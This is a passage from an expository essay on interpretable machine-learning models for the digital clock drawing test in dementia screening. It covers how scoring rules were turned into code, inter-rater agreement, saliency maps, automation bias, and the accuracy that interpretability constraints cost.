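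Rouleau's system gives four points for hands in the correct position, three for "slight errors in the placement of the hands", two for major errors, one for a single hand and none for no hands. The program measures the angle between each hand and the digit it should point to, and two thresholds separate correct, slight and major errors. The clinicians' starting values of 15 and 30 degrees are half and all of the distance between neighbouring numbers on a clock. With these values, a minute hand 10 degrees from the 2 is correct, one 20 degrees away is a slight error, and one 35 degrees away is a major error.

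The translation was imperfect. In the text of both clock papers, a slight error means that "at most one hand" is off by an angle between the thresholds, but the table in the 2015 paper has "at least one hand". A clock with both hands 20 degrees off gets three points under the table's wording but no score under the text's, because it doesn't count as correct, slightly wrong or badly wrong. The table's wording is probably the intended one, but under it a clock with one hand 20 degrees off and the other 40 degrees off fits both the three-point and the two-point line. A clinician would settle such a case without noticing the ambiguity, but a program's score depends on which line it checks first.

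For the clock face, "without gross distortion" became two conditions: the ellipse must not be too eccentric, and the outline must be sufficiently closed. The researchers tried eccentricity limits from 0.5 to 0.8. The strictest requires a width of at least 87 per cent of the length, and the loosest allows 60 per cent, a visibly oval shape.

They then chose the thresholds that gave the highest AUC in cross-validation. This fairly gave the old systems their best chance, but it changed what the words mean. "Slight" now covers whatever range of angles best separates patients from healthy people, instead of what a clinician would call slight. For the hands, the search included tolerances as small as 0 and 2 degrees. At ten past eleven, the hour hand of a real clock is 5 degrees past the 11, so a tolerance of 2 degrees would penalise a patient who drew it exactly right.

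The program leaves out some of the judgements in the manual scoring systems. Shulman's scale counts turning the page while writing the numbers as a minor error, but this could not be detected from the pen data. In Libon and colleagues' system, a score of 9 out of 10 covers slight errors in the hands or numbers, hands of equal length, and any self-correction, but the program checks only whether a hand misses its digit by more than a threshold. In other places the program does more than a person would. For Manos and Wu's system, which divides the clock into eighths, it tries 31 slightly different rotations of the dividing lines and keeps the one with the lowest error score.

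The researchers compared the AUCs of their automated versions with published AUCs for the manual systems and found them similar. This is weak evidence that the program reproduces clinicians' judgements, since two methods can have the same AUC and flag different people. The researchers considered a direct comparison impractical because clinicians would have had to score a large number of the clocks by hand.

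### How the simplest features were chosen

Souillard-Mandar and colleagues tried to avoid vague terms in their own models from the start. Their simplest features are ones they believed clinicians would largely agree on, such as whether a number is present, whether the hands have arrowheads, and whether there are easily noticeable stray marks. Neither clock paper reports an experiment in which two clinicians recorded these features for the same drawings, so the choice rests on the researchers' judgement. That judgement is plausible for a missing number but less so for some of the other features.

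The nine-line score is fairly easy to check. A clinician can check eight of its lines on the finished drawings and needs a watch for the ninth, the 60-second limit. Other models built on the same set are harder to check. In the five-rule list for memory impairment, only two rules can be fully checked afterwards. Two others use drawing times, and one depends on whether the patient drew the minute hand outwards from the centre, which requires watching the patient or recording the pen. The falling rule list includes the condition "fewer than 4 definite hooklets", although many hooklets are too small to see.

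The visible features also differ in how hard they are to judge. A clinician can check "minute hand within 15 degrees of the 10" without a protractor, because on an evenly spaced clock it means that the hand points closer to the 10 than to the 9 or the 11. "In the correct eighth" is harder to check, because clocks don't have lines dividing them into eighths. On a perfect clock, each non-anchor digit is 15 degrees from the nearest dividing line. If the digits are 3.5 centimetres from the centre, a digit has to move about 9 millimetres to cross the line. On a small clock with digits 1.5 centimetres from the centre, 4 millimetres is enough, which is less than the height of many handwritten digits. Patients with Parkinson's disease tend to write small digits, so clinicians would probably disagree more often about drawings by some of the people the test is meant to find.

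A feature is also easier to check by eye if few drawings fall near its cut-off. A clinician who misjudges angles by up to 5 degrees will misclassify only hands that lie within 5 degrees of the cut-off. Patients who are misled by the word "ten" presumably aim at the 10, so few of their hands should end up near the 15-degree cut-off. Small errors of aim probably don't leave a gap like this, so many drawings will fall near any cut-off between "correct" and "slight". A team could choose a cut-off with few drawings near it, even if this slightly lowers the AUC.

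The researchers learned the nine-line score's points from values measured by software, but a clinician using paper and an ordinary pen would have to judge those values by eye. Cowley, Farewell and colleagues (2019), in *Methodological standards for the development and evaluation of clinical prediction rules*, cite evidence that a rule can perform worse when people measure its inputs differently from one setting to the next. Souillard-Mandar and colleagues' (2016) claim that their models "remove any subjectivity" is true only if the software does the measuring. Clinicians measuring by eye would have to agree with the software as well as with each other.

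### Cohen's kappa

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of cases in which two people record the same value, but some of that agreement is luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed share of agreement and pₑ is the share expected by chance, given how often each person says yes.

Suppose two clinicians look at 100 clock drawings and record whether the numbers are badly spaced. Each says yes for 50 drawings, and they give the same answer for 80. If they had answered at random at the same rates, both would be expected to say yes for 0.5 × 0.5 = 25 per cent of the drawings and no for another 25 per cent, so the agreement expected by chance, pₑ, is 0.5. Kappa is then (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6, which means the clinicians achieved 60 per cent of the possible agreement beyond chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance,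 and 1 means perfect agreement.

Rare features make kappa unstable. The minute hand points to the 10 in about 4 per cent of tests in the vascular comparison. If two clinicians each find this mistake in 4 of 100 clocks, and three of those clocks are the same, they agree on 98 clocks and kappa is 0.74. If only two are the same, they still agree on 96 clocks, but kappa falls to 0.48. A feature worth six points in the nine-line score could pass or fail a test of agreement because of one drawing, unless the study includes many clocks with the mistake.

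For scores with several ordered levels, researchers use a weighted kappa, which counts a one-point disagreement as less serious than a five-point one.

### What researchers expect of a decision rule

According to Cowley and colleagues' summary, Stiell and Wells's *Methodologic Standards for the Development of Clinical Decision Rules in Emergency Medicine* (1999) recommends that researchers measure the reliability of each candidate feature and consider only those with good agreement beyond chance. This was uncommon at the time, since only one of the 29 reports in the 1997 review *Clinical prediction rules* had tested reproducibility.

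The Canadian rule for neck injuries was developed to this standard. *Canadian C-Spine Rule study for alert and stable trauma patients* (Stiell, Wells and colleagues, 2002) describes how it was derived from 8,924 patients at ten hospitals. Whenever two study physicians were available, the second examined the patient without knowing what the first had found. The researchers accepted a kappa of at least 0.6, and only findings above 0.6 that were also strongly linked to injury went into the final analysis. The badly spaced numbers in the example above would be exactly at that threshold, with clinicians disagreeing about one clock in five.

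The neck study also defined its findings in units that a doctor could use at the bedside. Tenderness counted if it lay in a strip 2 centimetres wide down the middle of the neck. The patient had to turn the head 45 degrees to each side, and a patient lying down had to lift it 8 centimetres off the stretcher. These definitions are as exact as an angle threshold in software, but they are based on what a person can see and feel. Doctors had an hour's training in the examination. One finding stayed vague, an injury elsewhere so painful that it made the neck examination unreliable. The study used the kappa test to catch any such finding if doctors disagreed on it too often.

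Good agreement on each feature does not guarantee agreement on the result. Clinicians could often disagree on a one-point line of the clock score without changing who gets flagged, while a rare disagreement about a lone hand could reverse the decision. *Validation of Prediction Rules for Computed Tomography Use in Children*, a study protocol for two rules that help doctors decide which injured children need a scan, therefore tests agreement on the whole rule. A second clinician examines the child within an hour of the first. For the abdominal rule, the researchers calculated that a sample of 680 children would give a 90 per cent chance of showing that kappa exceeds 0.6, if its true value is 0.7.

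A similar study of clock drawings would be much easier, because a drawing stays the same and any number of clinicians can score it years later. An injured child has to be examined a second time before the child's condition changes. Souillard-Mandar and colleagues had 2,169 first tests on file. If two family doctors who had not seen the software's values had scored a few hundred of them, the results would have shown how well the doctors agreed with each other and with the software on eight of the nine lines.

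### How well clinicians agree on clocks

Studies of manual scoring have found anything from near-perfect to mediocre agreement. Kehl-Floberg, Marks and colleagues (2023), in *Conventional clock drawing tests have low to moderate reliability and validity*, tested two systems on drawings by 310 older people living independently in Wisconsin. The weighted kappa was 0.94 for Rouleau's system and 0.88 for the Clock Drawing Interpretation Scale, which has 20 yes-or-no items. These are excellent figures for a system as loosely worded as Rouleau's, but they come from only 18 people's drawings, which one researcher rescored.

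Despite good agreement, the test was not accurate. At the best cut-off, Rouleau's system detected 59 per cent of the people whose Montreal Cognitive Assessment score suggested mild impairment and cleared 71 per cent of the others. This comparison probably overstates the clock test's accuracy, because the Montreal test also includes a clock drawing. The clock-face item provided almost no information about people's thinking, which gives some support for leaving it out of the nine-line score.

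In *Clock Drawing Test Performance in Rural Vietnam*, two trained raters scored 1,060 drawings and gave the same score in 64.6 per cent of cases. The intraclass correlation, which compares the variation between drawings with the variation between raters, was 0.79 for a single rater and 0.88 for the average of two. In a clinic, normally only one person scores a patient's drawing.

The version of the intraclass correlation used in Vietnam ignores any constant difference between raters. If one rater always scored a point higher than the other, they would never agree on a score, but the correlation would still be 1. This is a serious limitation for a screening tool, because the two raters would refer different patients when using the same threshold.

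Experts do differ in this way. In *Digital Clock and Recall*, Gomes-Osman, Borson and colleagues (2024) asked two neuropsychologists, each with more than 35 years' experience, to score clocks drawn by 508 people according to the Mini-Cog rules. Agreement was good to excellent by the same kind of correlation, but one of them gave significantly higher scores (p < 0.0001), and the difference came from the clocks. The Mini-Cog rules contain no words like "slight" or "gross". A normal clock has the numbers 1 to 12, each once and in the right order, and two hands, one pointing to the 11 and one to the 2. But the rules don't define how close counts as pointing, which may be where the experts disagreed. The study comes from Linus Health, which developed a digital version of the test and so has an interest in showing the weaknesses of scoring by hand.

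More detailed instructions may help. *Specific algorithm method of scoring the Clock Drawing Test* (Mendes-Santos, Mograbi and colleagues, 2015) gives an explicit scoring procedure for an older scale. Six examiners used it to score clocks drawn by 30 healthy older people. The paper reports high agreement with p < 0.01, but this p-value shows only that agreement was better than chance. Over half of the 100 healthy people in the wider study received a score of 5, the category for numbers that are crowded together or in reverse order. Examiners can follow a clear rule consistently and still give many healthy people a poor score.

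All of these studies measured agreement on scores, not on single observations such as a missing hour hand. Clinicians agreed well on total scores in some cases but not in others. Whether they agree on the simplest features remains untested.

### Features that a network finds

People proposed the features described so far, but a neural network can also find features in the drawings, and some of these are visible. Bandyopadhyay, Wittmayer and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable semi-supervised deep learning*, used a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each picture into a few numbers and then tries to redraw it from them. The network learned from 23,521 clocks without diagnostic information and reduced each to ten numbers. To find out what a number represented, the researchers changed it while keeping the other nine fixed and watched how the redrawn clock changed.

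Changing one of the ten numbers made the clock rounder or flatter, changing another moved the point where the hands meet, and changing a third made the face avocado-shaped, wider at one end. Patients with dementia tended to draw small, flattened, avocado-shaped clocks with misplaced hands, compared with other people of similar age and education. A classifier using only the ten numbers reached an AUC of 0.86.

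A doctor can see that a clock is small or avocado-shaped, properties that traditional scoring systems mostly overlook, but can't verify the network's numbers by eye. "Size" is the researchers' name for a number that changed the brightness of the redrawn picture. The software had resized every clock to 64 by 64 pixels, which made large clocks fainter, so the network inferred size from faintness. A small clock drawn with light strokes might therefore get the same value as a large one, and a doctor couldn't tell this from the program's output, even after measuring the clock. The names are also approximate, because pushing any of the ten numbers to an extreme also made digits disappear from the redrawn clock.

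Resizing also blurred the digits, tick marks and arrowheads, so the network could not use several features that clinicians find easiest to check. *Variational autoencoder provides proof of concept* (Bandyopadhyay, Dion and colleagues, 2022) shows the consequences in the test drawings that an earlier, two-number version by the same group misclassified. The dementia clocks it missed had round faces of normal size, but their hands were missing, or short and out of place. Some of the healthy people it flagged had drawn a complete circle, but the software had cut part of it off before the network received the picture. A doctor looking at the original drawings would easily notice either mistake.

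Clinicians could instead use the network as a source of ideas for features. They could define clock size as the width in centimetres, measure it with a ruler, and test its accuracy and the agreement between raters. The definition would have to specify the paper size, since the people in the 2023 study drew on half-sheets and would presumably have drawn larger clocks on a full page. Clinicians could then see the feature and measure it exactly without the network.

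### Saliency maps

When a network classifies a picture directly, developers often add a saliency map, which colours each pixel by how strongly it influenced the result. Mayne, Rogers and colleagues compared eight ways of making such maps for sketches in *Automating the Clock Drawing Test with Deep Learning and Saliency Maps*. Their networks learned to tell clocks from 17 other kinds of drawing, such as butterflies and pizzas, but not to recognise impairment.

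The test replaced the network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer, and regenerated the maps. A map that reflects what the network has learned should change completely. Maps from one method, guided backpropagation, still had a correlation of 0.56 with the originals after all the weights were random. The method mostly traced the outlines of the drawing, as an edge detector would, so its maps would have looked convincing even for a network with random weights. The best method, which averages over many slightly altered copies of the drawing, had a correlation of about 0.01.

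A map that passes this test depends on what the network learned, but the network may still have learned the wrong thing. The map also marks a location without giving a value. If the minute hand is highlighted, the doctor can't tell whether the network responded to its angle, its length or a wobble in the line, and so has nothing to compare with the drawing. A doctor could check a written statement such as "minute hand points to the 10" by looking at the drawing.

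### Do clinicians check?

An easily checked feature is only useful if clinicians check it. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, could make such a feature no safer than a hidden one.

In a randomised study published in JAMA in 2023, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues asked 457 hospital clinicians to identify the likely cause of acute respiratory failure from descriptions of patients. Without help, the clinicians were right 73 per cent of the time. Predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered this by 11.3 percentage points. The researchers also tested the predictions with picture explanations that highlighted irrelevant parts of the X-ray. These should have alerted clinicians to the faulty model, but most did not notice the problem. Accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, which was not significantly different from the fall without explanations.

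The study tested saliency-type pictures, not plain statements that a clinician can compare with a drawing, so it doesn't show that doctors would overlook a wrongly reported clock hand. They might do better, because looking for a hand is quicker and more familiar than interpreting a heat map. But in the apartment-price experiments, people who could see a model's weights corrected a serious mistake less often, which is a reason not to assume that doctors will check something just because it is visible.

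In a hypothetical case, software gets a feature wrong in 5 per cent of drawings. If doctors check half of the drawings and notice 80 per cent of the errors in those, 3 per cent of all drawings still have a wrong value. Making the feature easier to see could raise the 80 per cent, but it would do little to catch errors in drawings nobody checks.

People who know a colleague's answer tend to repeat it, so the second physician in the neck-injury study did not know the first one's findings. A doctor who reads "hour hand: present" before looking at the clock is prone to the same bias. To reduce it, screening software could ask the doctor to record two or three features before it displays its own values, then flag any disagreement. This would take a few seconds per patient and provide a running measure of agreement between doctors and the software. It would also give some support to the claim that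 clinicians can review a program's reasoning independently, which the US Food and Drug Administration considers when it decides which software to regulate.

Checking a positive result is less work than checking a negative one. If a patient has seven fault points, six for the minute hand and one for slowness, the doctor only has to confirm the position of the minute hand, since those six points are enough for a flag. If the program reports no faults, the doctor has to check all nine lines to be sure it missed none. Doctors are more likely to recheck a drawing the program flagged than one it passed, so errors that make ill people look healthy, like the missing hands in the 2022 study, would be the least likely to be noticed.

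## What the criteria cost in accuracy

A doctor who judges the clock hands by eye and adds up nine lines ignores most of what the digital pen recorded. To estimate how much accuracy this loses, Souillard-Mandar and colleagues trained different kinds of models on the same patients. Some could use every measurement and any calculation, while others had to meet one or more of the criteria.

### The clock experiment

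The researchers compared three groups of patients with the 406 healthy participants from the Framingham study, with one screening task for each group and a fourth for all 453 patients together. The memory group had 206 people with Alzheimer's disease, mostly at an early stage, or with mild impairment that mainly affected memory. Another 121 people had vascular cognitive disorders, and 126 had Parkinson's disease.

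For each task, Souillard-Mandar and colleagues used five-fold cross-validation. They divided the tests into five parts with the same mix of patients and healthy people, trained a model on four parts, and tested it on the fifth, repeating this until they had tested on each part once. The AUCs below are averages of the five results. In the memory task, each part contained about 41 patients and 81 healthy people.

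Six standard methods could use all the features. Two each built a single decision tree. The other four were a random forest, 500 boosted trees (each correcting errors left by the earlier ones), a support vector machine (which can separate two groups with a curved boundary), and logistic regression with a penalty that sets many of its weights to zero.

The baseline was the seven operationalised scoring systems. Their thresholds were tuned, so their results are a generous estimate of what the manual systems can do. On the memory task, the systems of Manos and Wu and of Royall and colleagues had an AUC of 0.73, Mendez's had 0.72, Shulman's and Libon's had 0.67, and Rouleau's had 0.61. The Mini-Cog's clock rule had the lowest AUC, 0.57, though the full Mini-Cog also includes a memory test.

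| Features allowed | Form of the model | Memory | Vascular | Parkinson's | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Best standard method | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| 200 informative ones | Rule list | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| 200 informative ones | Point score (SLIM) | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Simplest | Best standard method | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Simplest | Rule list | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
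| Simplest | Point score (SLIM) | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Those in manual systems | Best manual system | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.70 |

### Checkable inputs and short forms

For memory impairment, restricting the inputs to the simplest features, which a clinician can check by eye, lowers the best AUC from 0.93 to 0.83. Requiring the model to be short as well lowers the AUC by another 0.01 for a rule list and 0.05 for a point score such as the nine-line score. Counted this way, the restriction on inputs accounts for two thirds of the nine-line score's total loss of 0.15.

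The other three tasks give the same result for rule lists. Using the simplest features lowers accuracy by 0.06 to 0.08, and the rule list's short form lowers it by a further 0.01 to 0.03. The point-score form lowers accuracy more, by 0.05 for Parkinson's disease, 0.07 for vascular disorders and 0.09 for all three conditions together, so in two of the four tasks the loss from the form is larger than the loss from the features.

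The loss is probably largest for the combined task because one set of points has to fit three different illnesses. People with memory disorders spend a smaller share of the test with the pen on the paper than healthy people do, while people with Parkinson's disease take a long time to draw because they move slowly. A rule list can treat a slow drawing differently depending on what else is wrong with the clock, but a point score always gives it the same number of points.

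These figures come from restricting the features first and the form second. Reversing the order changes the split. A point score that can choose from 200 informative features, including ones that only the pen can measure, has an AUC of 0.83 for memory impairment. With the form restricted first, the short form accounts for 0.10 of the loss and the switch to the simplest features for 0.05. Averaged over the two orders, features and form each account for half of the 0.15 loss.

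The effects of the two restrictions overlap because a model reaches an AUC of 0.93 only by combining many measurements in a long calculation. Giving up either the pen's measurements or the long calculation lowers the AUC to about 0.83, and then giving up the other as well lowers it much less. If a clinic has already decided to use a short rule list, letting the list use the pen's measurements changes its AUC by between −0.02 and +0.03 on these data, which hardly justifies buying the pen.

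The experiment does not measure how much requiring understandability alone reduces accuracy, because the simplest features are supposed to be both easy to check and easy to understand. Neither clock paper compares scores trained with and without the understandability penalty.

Clinicians could also record the simplest features, which they can check, and let a computer do the arithmetic. Souillard-Mandar and colleagues suggest this approach, which would give an AUC of 0.82 to 0.83. The manual systems do badly partly because of how they combine their features. When the standard methods used the same features, the best AUCs were between 0.82 and 0.86, compared with 0.70 to 0.73 for the best manual systems.

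On the harder task of telling one group of patients from everyone else in the database, the criteria remove nearly all of the improvement over the best manual systems. The best standard methods had AUCs of 0.79 to 0.83 with all features and 0.72 to 0.74 with the simplest. Point scores built from the simplest features had AUCs of 0.66 to 0.69, compared with 0.64 to 0.69 for the best manual systems.

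### From AUC to patients

An AUC describes pairs of people, but a clinic needs to know how many patients it will miss. Converting one into the other requires assumptions. Suppose that a model's scores follow a bell curve in both groups, that the curves have the same standard deviation, and that the impaired group's average is d standard deviations higher. Then

AUC = Φ(d/√2),

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below the point z standard deviations above its average. To pass 90 per cent of healthy people, the threshold has to be 1.28 standard deviations above the healthy average. The share of impaired people who score above it is Φ(d − 1.28). For the nine-line score, an AUC of 0.78 gives d = 1.09, and Φ(−0.19) is 0.42, so the score finds 42 of every 100 impaired people.

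| Model for memory impairment | AUC | Found, of 100 impaired people | Share of flagged people who are impaired, if 1 in 10 is |
|---|---|---|---|
| All features, best standard method | 0.93 | 79 | 47% |
| Simplest features, best standard method | 0.83 | 53 | 37% |
| Simplest features, rule list | 0.82 | 51 | 36% |
| Simplest features, nine-line score | 0.78 | 42 | 32% |
| Best manual system | 0.73 | 34 | 27% |

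Under these assumptions, a clinic that uses the nine-line score instead of the best black box misses 37 more of every 100 impaired people. Compared with the best manual system, the score finds eight more and the rule list finds 17 more, with no increase in false alarms.

This is an illustration, not a result of the study. Real scores do not follow neat bell curves, and a list of five rules can give only six different risks, so a clinic could not set its specificity to exactly 90 per cent. The gap also depends on the threshold. At a specificity of 80 per cent, the best black box would find 89 of 100 impaired people and the nine-line score 60, a difference of 29.

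### How reliable the figures are

The AUCs varied a good deal between the five test parts, with standard deviations from 0.05 to 0.13 in the 2016 paper's main comparison. The test parts for vascular disorders contained only about 24 patients each. A standard deviation of 0.09 would mean a standard error of about 0.04 for the average if the five results were independent, but the training sets overlap, which the researchers acknowledge weakens their significance tests. A difference of 0.01 between a rule list and the best standard method is therefore well within the noise. The loss from using only the simplest features is more credible because it appears in all four tasks, although all four use the same 406 healthy people.

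Reporting the best of several methods also exaggerates the accuracy lost to the criteria. The 0.93 for memory impairment comes from boosted trees, while the random forest and the support vector machine had 0.89 and logistic regression had 0.88. If the researchers had chosen a random forest in advance, the nine-line score's loss would have been 0.11 instead of 0.15. The baseline is also the best of seven manual systems for each task, so the nine-line score's lead over manual scoring may be slightly larger than it seems.

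The patients and the healthy people came from different sources. If the groups differed in age or schooling, or if staff gave the test differently, a model could learn those differences instead of the signs of disease. A model with hundreds of pen measurements has more ways to do this than a nine-line score, so the criteria may reduce accuracy less than they seem to. Only a test on people from elsewhere could settle this, and Souillard-Mandar and colleagues say their models still need testing in clinical use.

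AUC is also a slightly unfair measure of a SLIM score, because it depends on the whole ranking, while SLIM optimises decisions at only one threshold. The 2015 paper's appendix gives the F-score, which depends on a single threshold. The F-score is the harmonic mean of sensitivity and the share of flagged people who are ill, so it is low if either of them is low.

The point score's F-scores are also weak. For memory impairment, the best standard method with all features had an F-score of 0.82, the rule list 0.74, the point score 0.66 and the best manual system 0.59. Flagging everyone would give 0.50, because 206 of the 612 people were ill. For all three conditions together, the point score had 0.72 and the best manual system 0.71, while flagging everyone would give 0.69. The rule list had 0.79, which is another reason to prefer it for detecting all three conditions together.

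### Whether interpretability has to cost accuracy

The clock results look like evidence against the view of Rudin, one of the researchers who produced them. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she argues for interpretable models and regards the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability as a myth, at least for data with meaningful features, which are common in medicine. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) summarises her reasoning. She argues that different methods perform similarly on such data, and that people who understand a model can find problems in the data and fix them before training the next version. This may improve accuracy more than a complicated method would.

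A later paper, *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), finds no evidence of a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, but reports that accuracy almost always falls when a model has to be sparse, particularly if it is extremely small. The score, a sum of nine whole-number lines, is extremely small, so the clock experiment does not contradict Rudin's position. But her position gives little reason to expect a score that fits on a card to be as accurate as a larger model.

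The disagreement about trade-offs is mostly about whether restricting a model's form reduces its accuracy when the data stay the same. Part of the accuracy lost under the clock criteria comes instead from restricting the features, because no method can recover the length of a pause from the visible ones. The clock study doesn't test Rudin's point that an interpretable model can help researchers improve the next version, because the researchers compared models on a fixed dataset and did not report whether reading the scores led to better features.

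The best-known evidence on model form compares machine learning with ordinary logistic regression. In *A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning*, Christodoulou, Ma and colleagues (2019) searched Medline for studies from January 2016 to August 2017 and included 71. The typical study had 1,250 patients and 19 predictors. The most common machine learning methods were decision trees, random forests, neural networks and support vector machines, much the same as in the clock study.

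The 71 studies included 282 comparisons between machine learning and logistic regression. The reviewers measured differences in AUC on the logit scale, ln(AUC/(1 − AUC)), which stretches out differences near 1. In the 145 comparisons with a low risk of bias, the average difference was 0.00, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.18 to 0.18. If logistic regression has an AUC of 0.75, that interval puts machine learning between about 0.71 and 0.78. Machine learning had an average advantage only in the 137 comparisons with a high risk of bias, where it was ahead by 0.34, enough to raise an AUC of 0.75 to 0.81.

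That review is less relevant to the clock criteria than its title suggests. A statistician can easily read a logistic regression model with 19 decimal weights, but a doctor could not work it out at the bedside, and its inputs need not be visible. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) add in *Beyond Comparing Machine Learning and Logistic Regression in Clinical Prediction Modelling* that the review compared only AUCs. Of the 71 studies, 56 did not report calibration (whether the predicted risks match how often the event happens), and only one reported whether using the model would do more good than harm.

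Hu and colleagues also explain why logistic regression often performs about as well as more flexible methods in medicine. Clinical tables tend to be small and noisy, with a few predictors that doctors have already chosen as informative, so a flexible method can find little additional signal and is likely to fit chance patterns. They cite a study in which a random forest needed more than 20 times as many ill patients per predictor as logistic regression to perform stably. The clock data are also small, with 206 memory patients, but they contain several hundred raw measurements that nobody had narrowed down beforehand.

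### Comparisons since 2025

The methods in the 2019 review and the clock study are now a decade old. A newer competitor is TabPFN, a tabular foundation model trained on millions of artificial tables. Given a table of patients with known outcomes, it predicts the outcomes of new patients without further training. This approach should suit small medical datasets especially well.

Wu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic evaluation of machine learning models for clinical risk prediction*, tested ten models on eight datasets from one Chinese hospital. On four of them, the AUCs of logistic regression and TabPFN were as follows:

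| Prediction | Patients | Logistic regression | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke of unknown cause, from laboratory tests | 289 | 0.831 | 0.887 |
| Stroke of unknown cause, from heart ultrasound | 310 | 0.785 | 0.784 |
| Adenomyosis, a disorder of the womb | 1,192 | 0.887 | 0.901 |
| Blood clots in intensive care | 789 | 0.693 | 0.777 |

Logistic regression lost almost no AUC on two of these tasks and between 0.05 and 0.09 on the other two. A higher AUC did not always make a model useful. At the thresholds the researchers used for blood clots, TabPFN detected about 8 per cent of the patients who had them and logistic regression detected 0.3 per cent, so neither would work as a screening tool without a much lower threshold. Some newer methods also did much worse than the old ones. TabNet, a neural network for tabular data that shows which features it used, had an AUC of 0.35 on the first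 dataset, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

The medical task closest to the clock study is predicting cognitive impairment in people with Parkinson's disease. *Prediction of cognitive impairment in Parkinson's disease using TabPFN* gave every model the same ten predictors, so the models differed only in form. TabPFN had an AUC of 0.82, a random forest 0.79 and logistic regression 0.73. The researchers warn that the sample was too small to rank the models with confidence, and the spread in AUC between test parts was as much as 0.10.

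TabPFN has less of an advantage over other black boxes on larger datasets. *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* (Shaktah, Gustav and colleagues, 2026) compared it with twelve older methods on twelve tasks, with between 788 and 139,528 patients. The best older method beat TabPFN on ten of the twelve tasks, mostly by less than 0.02. Comparing the best of twelve methods with a single competitor favours the older methods. The older methods that won were all boosted trees or random forests, never an interpretable model such as logistic regression.

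A newer version, TabPFN-3, shows a similar pattern. According to *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026), the model had an AUC of 0.842 on a small diabetes dataset, compared with 0.828 for XGBoost, a popular version of boosted trees. On a large set of intensive care records, TabPFN-3 had a lower AUC than XGBoost, 0.792 against 0.819. Outside medicine, *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) reports that TabPFN-3 had a higher average AUC than logistic regression on all 14 loan-default datasets.

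Some results still favour regression over machine learning. *Systematic evaluation of predictive models for futile recanalization before thrombectomy*, a review of models that predict which stroke patients will do badly even after doctors reopen the blocked artery, reports an average AUC of 0.83 for regression and 0.81 for machine learning. The machine learning models ranged from 0.65 to 0.98, and the regression models from 0.78 to 0.87. The averages come from different patients, so they do not show which method is better, but the wide range for machine learning suggests that some of those models fit chance patterns in small samples.

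In the newer comparisons, logistic regression had an AUC between 0 and about 0.09 lower than the best available black box, depending on the dataset. The 2019 finding of no average difference may be out of date for small tables. The newer comparisons don't measure how much more accuracy a nine-line score loses. The clock study's 0.93 is not an upper limit, because a current method might do better with the same pen recordings. Methods for building short scores have also improved, and AgentScore's six-item checklists came within 0.01 of logistic regression on average.

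### The case for accuracy

If a black box would find 37 more impaired people in every hundred, patients have a reason to object to a simpler score. The philosopher Alex John London argued more generally in 2019 that any preference for a less accurate model puts patients at risk. Without concrete assurance that other benefits will make up for this, he wrote, "a blanket preference for simpler models is simply a lethal prejudice". Hatherley and colleagues reply to his argument at length.

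Medicine already relies on treatments that nobody fully understands. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and lithium has stabilised patients' moods for half a century without a settled explanation. Doctors' own reasoning is often hidden too, and they may invent a neat explanation for a decision afterwards. Explanations can also do harm. Surgeons long removed far more tissue than necessary from women with breast cancer because they believed a plausible theory that this would prevent the cancer from returning, which clinical trials eventually disproved.

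Patients may agree with London. Hatherley and colleagues cite a study in which citizens' jury participants were less likely to put interpretability ahead of accuracy in healthcare than in other fields.

However, the comparison with drugs sets a high standard of evidence. Doctors can trust a drug they don't understand because trials have compared patients who took it with patients who did not. The black boxes in the clock study have only been cross-validated on one collection of patients and volunteers. London's argument supports using a black box that has passed tests in the setting where doctors will use it. Neither the model with an AUC of 0.93 nor the nine-line score has passed such tests, so the argument gives no reason to prefer either until they are done.

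Tests on past records would not have caught the asthma pattern in the pneumonia model, because the pattern was true of those records. A trial in which the model decided whom to admit could have revealed the problem, but only by sending home patients who needed intensive care, so reading the model was a safer way to find it.

Some researchers hope to avoid choosing between accuracy and interpretability by adding post-hoc explanations to an accurate black box. Hatherley and colleagues, drawing partly on a 2021 article by Ghassemi and colleagues, reject this because such explanations only approximate what the black box computes. They also point out that explaining a judgement doesn't justify it. A doctor could be correctly told that a program flagged a patient because of the width of the digits and still have no reason to believe that wide digits are a sign of illness.

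Hatherley and colleagues reply to London that accuracy does not automatically improve patients' health, because doctors have to act on the result. Experts often reject an algorithm after seeing it make small mistakes, even when following it would give better results, especially when they cannot see how it works. If doctors ignore an accurate black box, a less accurate model that they trust could help more patients. Designers would then have a reason to prefer the simpler model even if the doctors' distrust were only prejudice.

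Suppose doctors follow up 90 per cent of the people whom the nine-line score flags. On the illustrative figures, they would then examine about 38 of every 100 impaired people. The black box flags 79, so doctors would have to distrust it enough to ignore more than half of its results before they examined as few. That is possible, but there is little evidence that follow-up would differ so much between the two models. In the apartment-price experiments, people followed a clear two-feature model no more closely than a black box, although doctors have a professional duty to justify a referral and may care more about seeing the reasons.

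Accuracy also matters less for some uses than for others. Hatherley and colleagues describe interviews in which some pathologists wanted a program only to point out suspicious areas on a slide. They would judge those areas themselves, so they did not need the program to be very accurate. A screening tool has a similar role for the people it flags, since a full examination follows. Nobody re-examines the people it passes, so the cases it misses go uncaught.

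Hatherley and colleagues accept that black boxes could bring large benefits in medicine, and object only to a blanket preference for accuracy. Rudin is stricter and, by their account, would allow a black box for high-stakes decisions only if no interpretable model can match it. On the clock data, the best short model for memory impairment had an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.93 for the black box, so the black box would seem to meet her condition.

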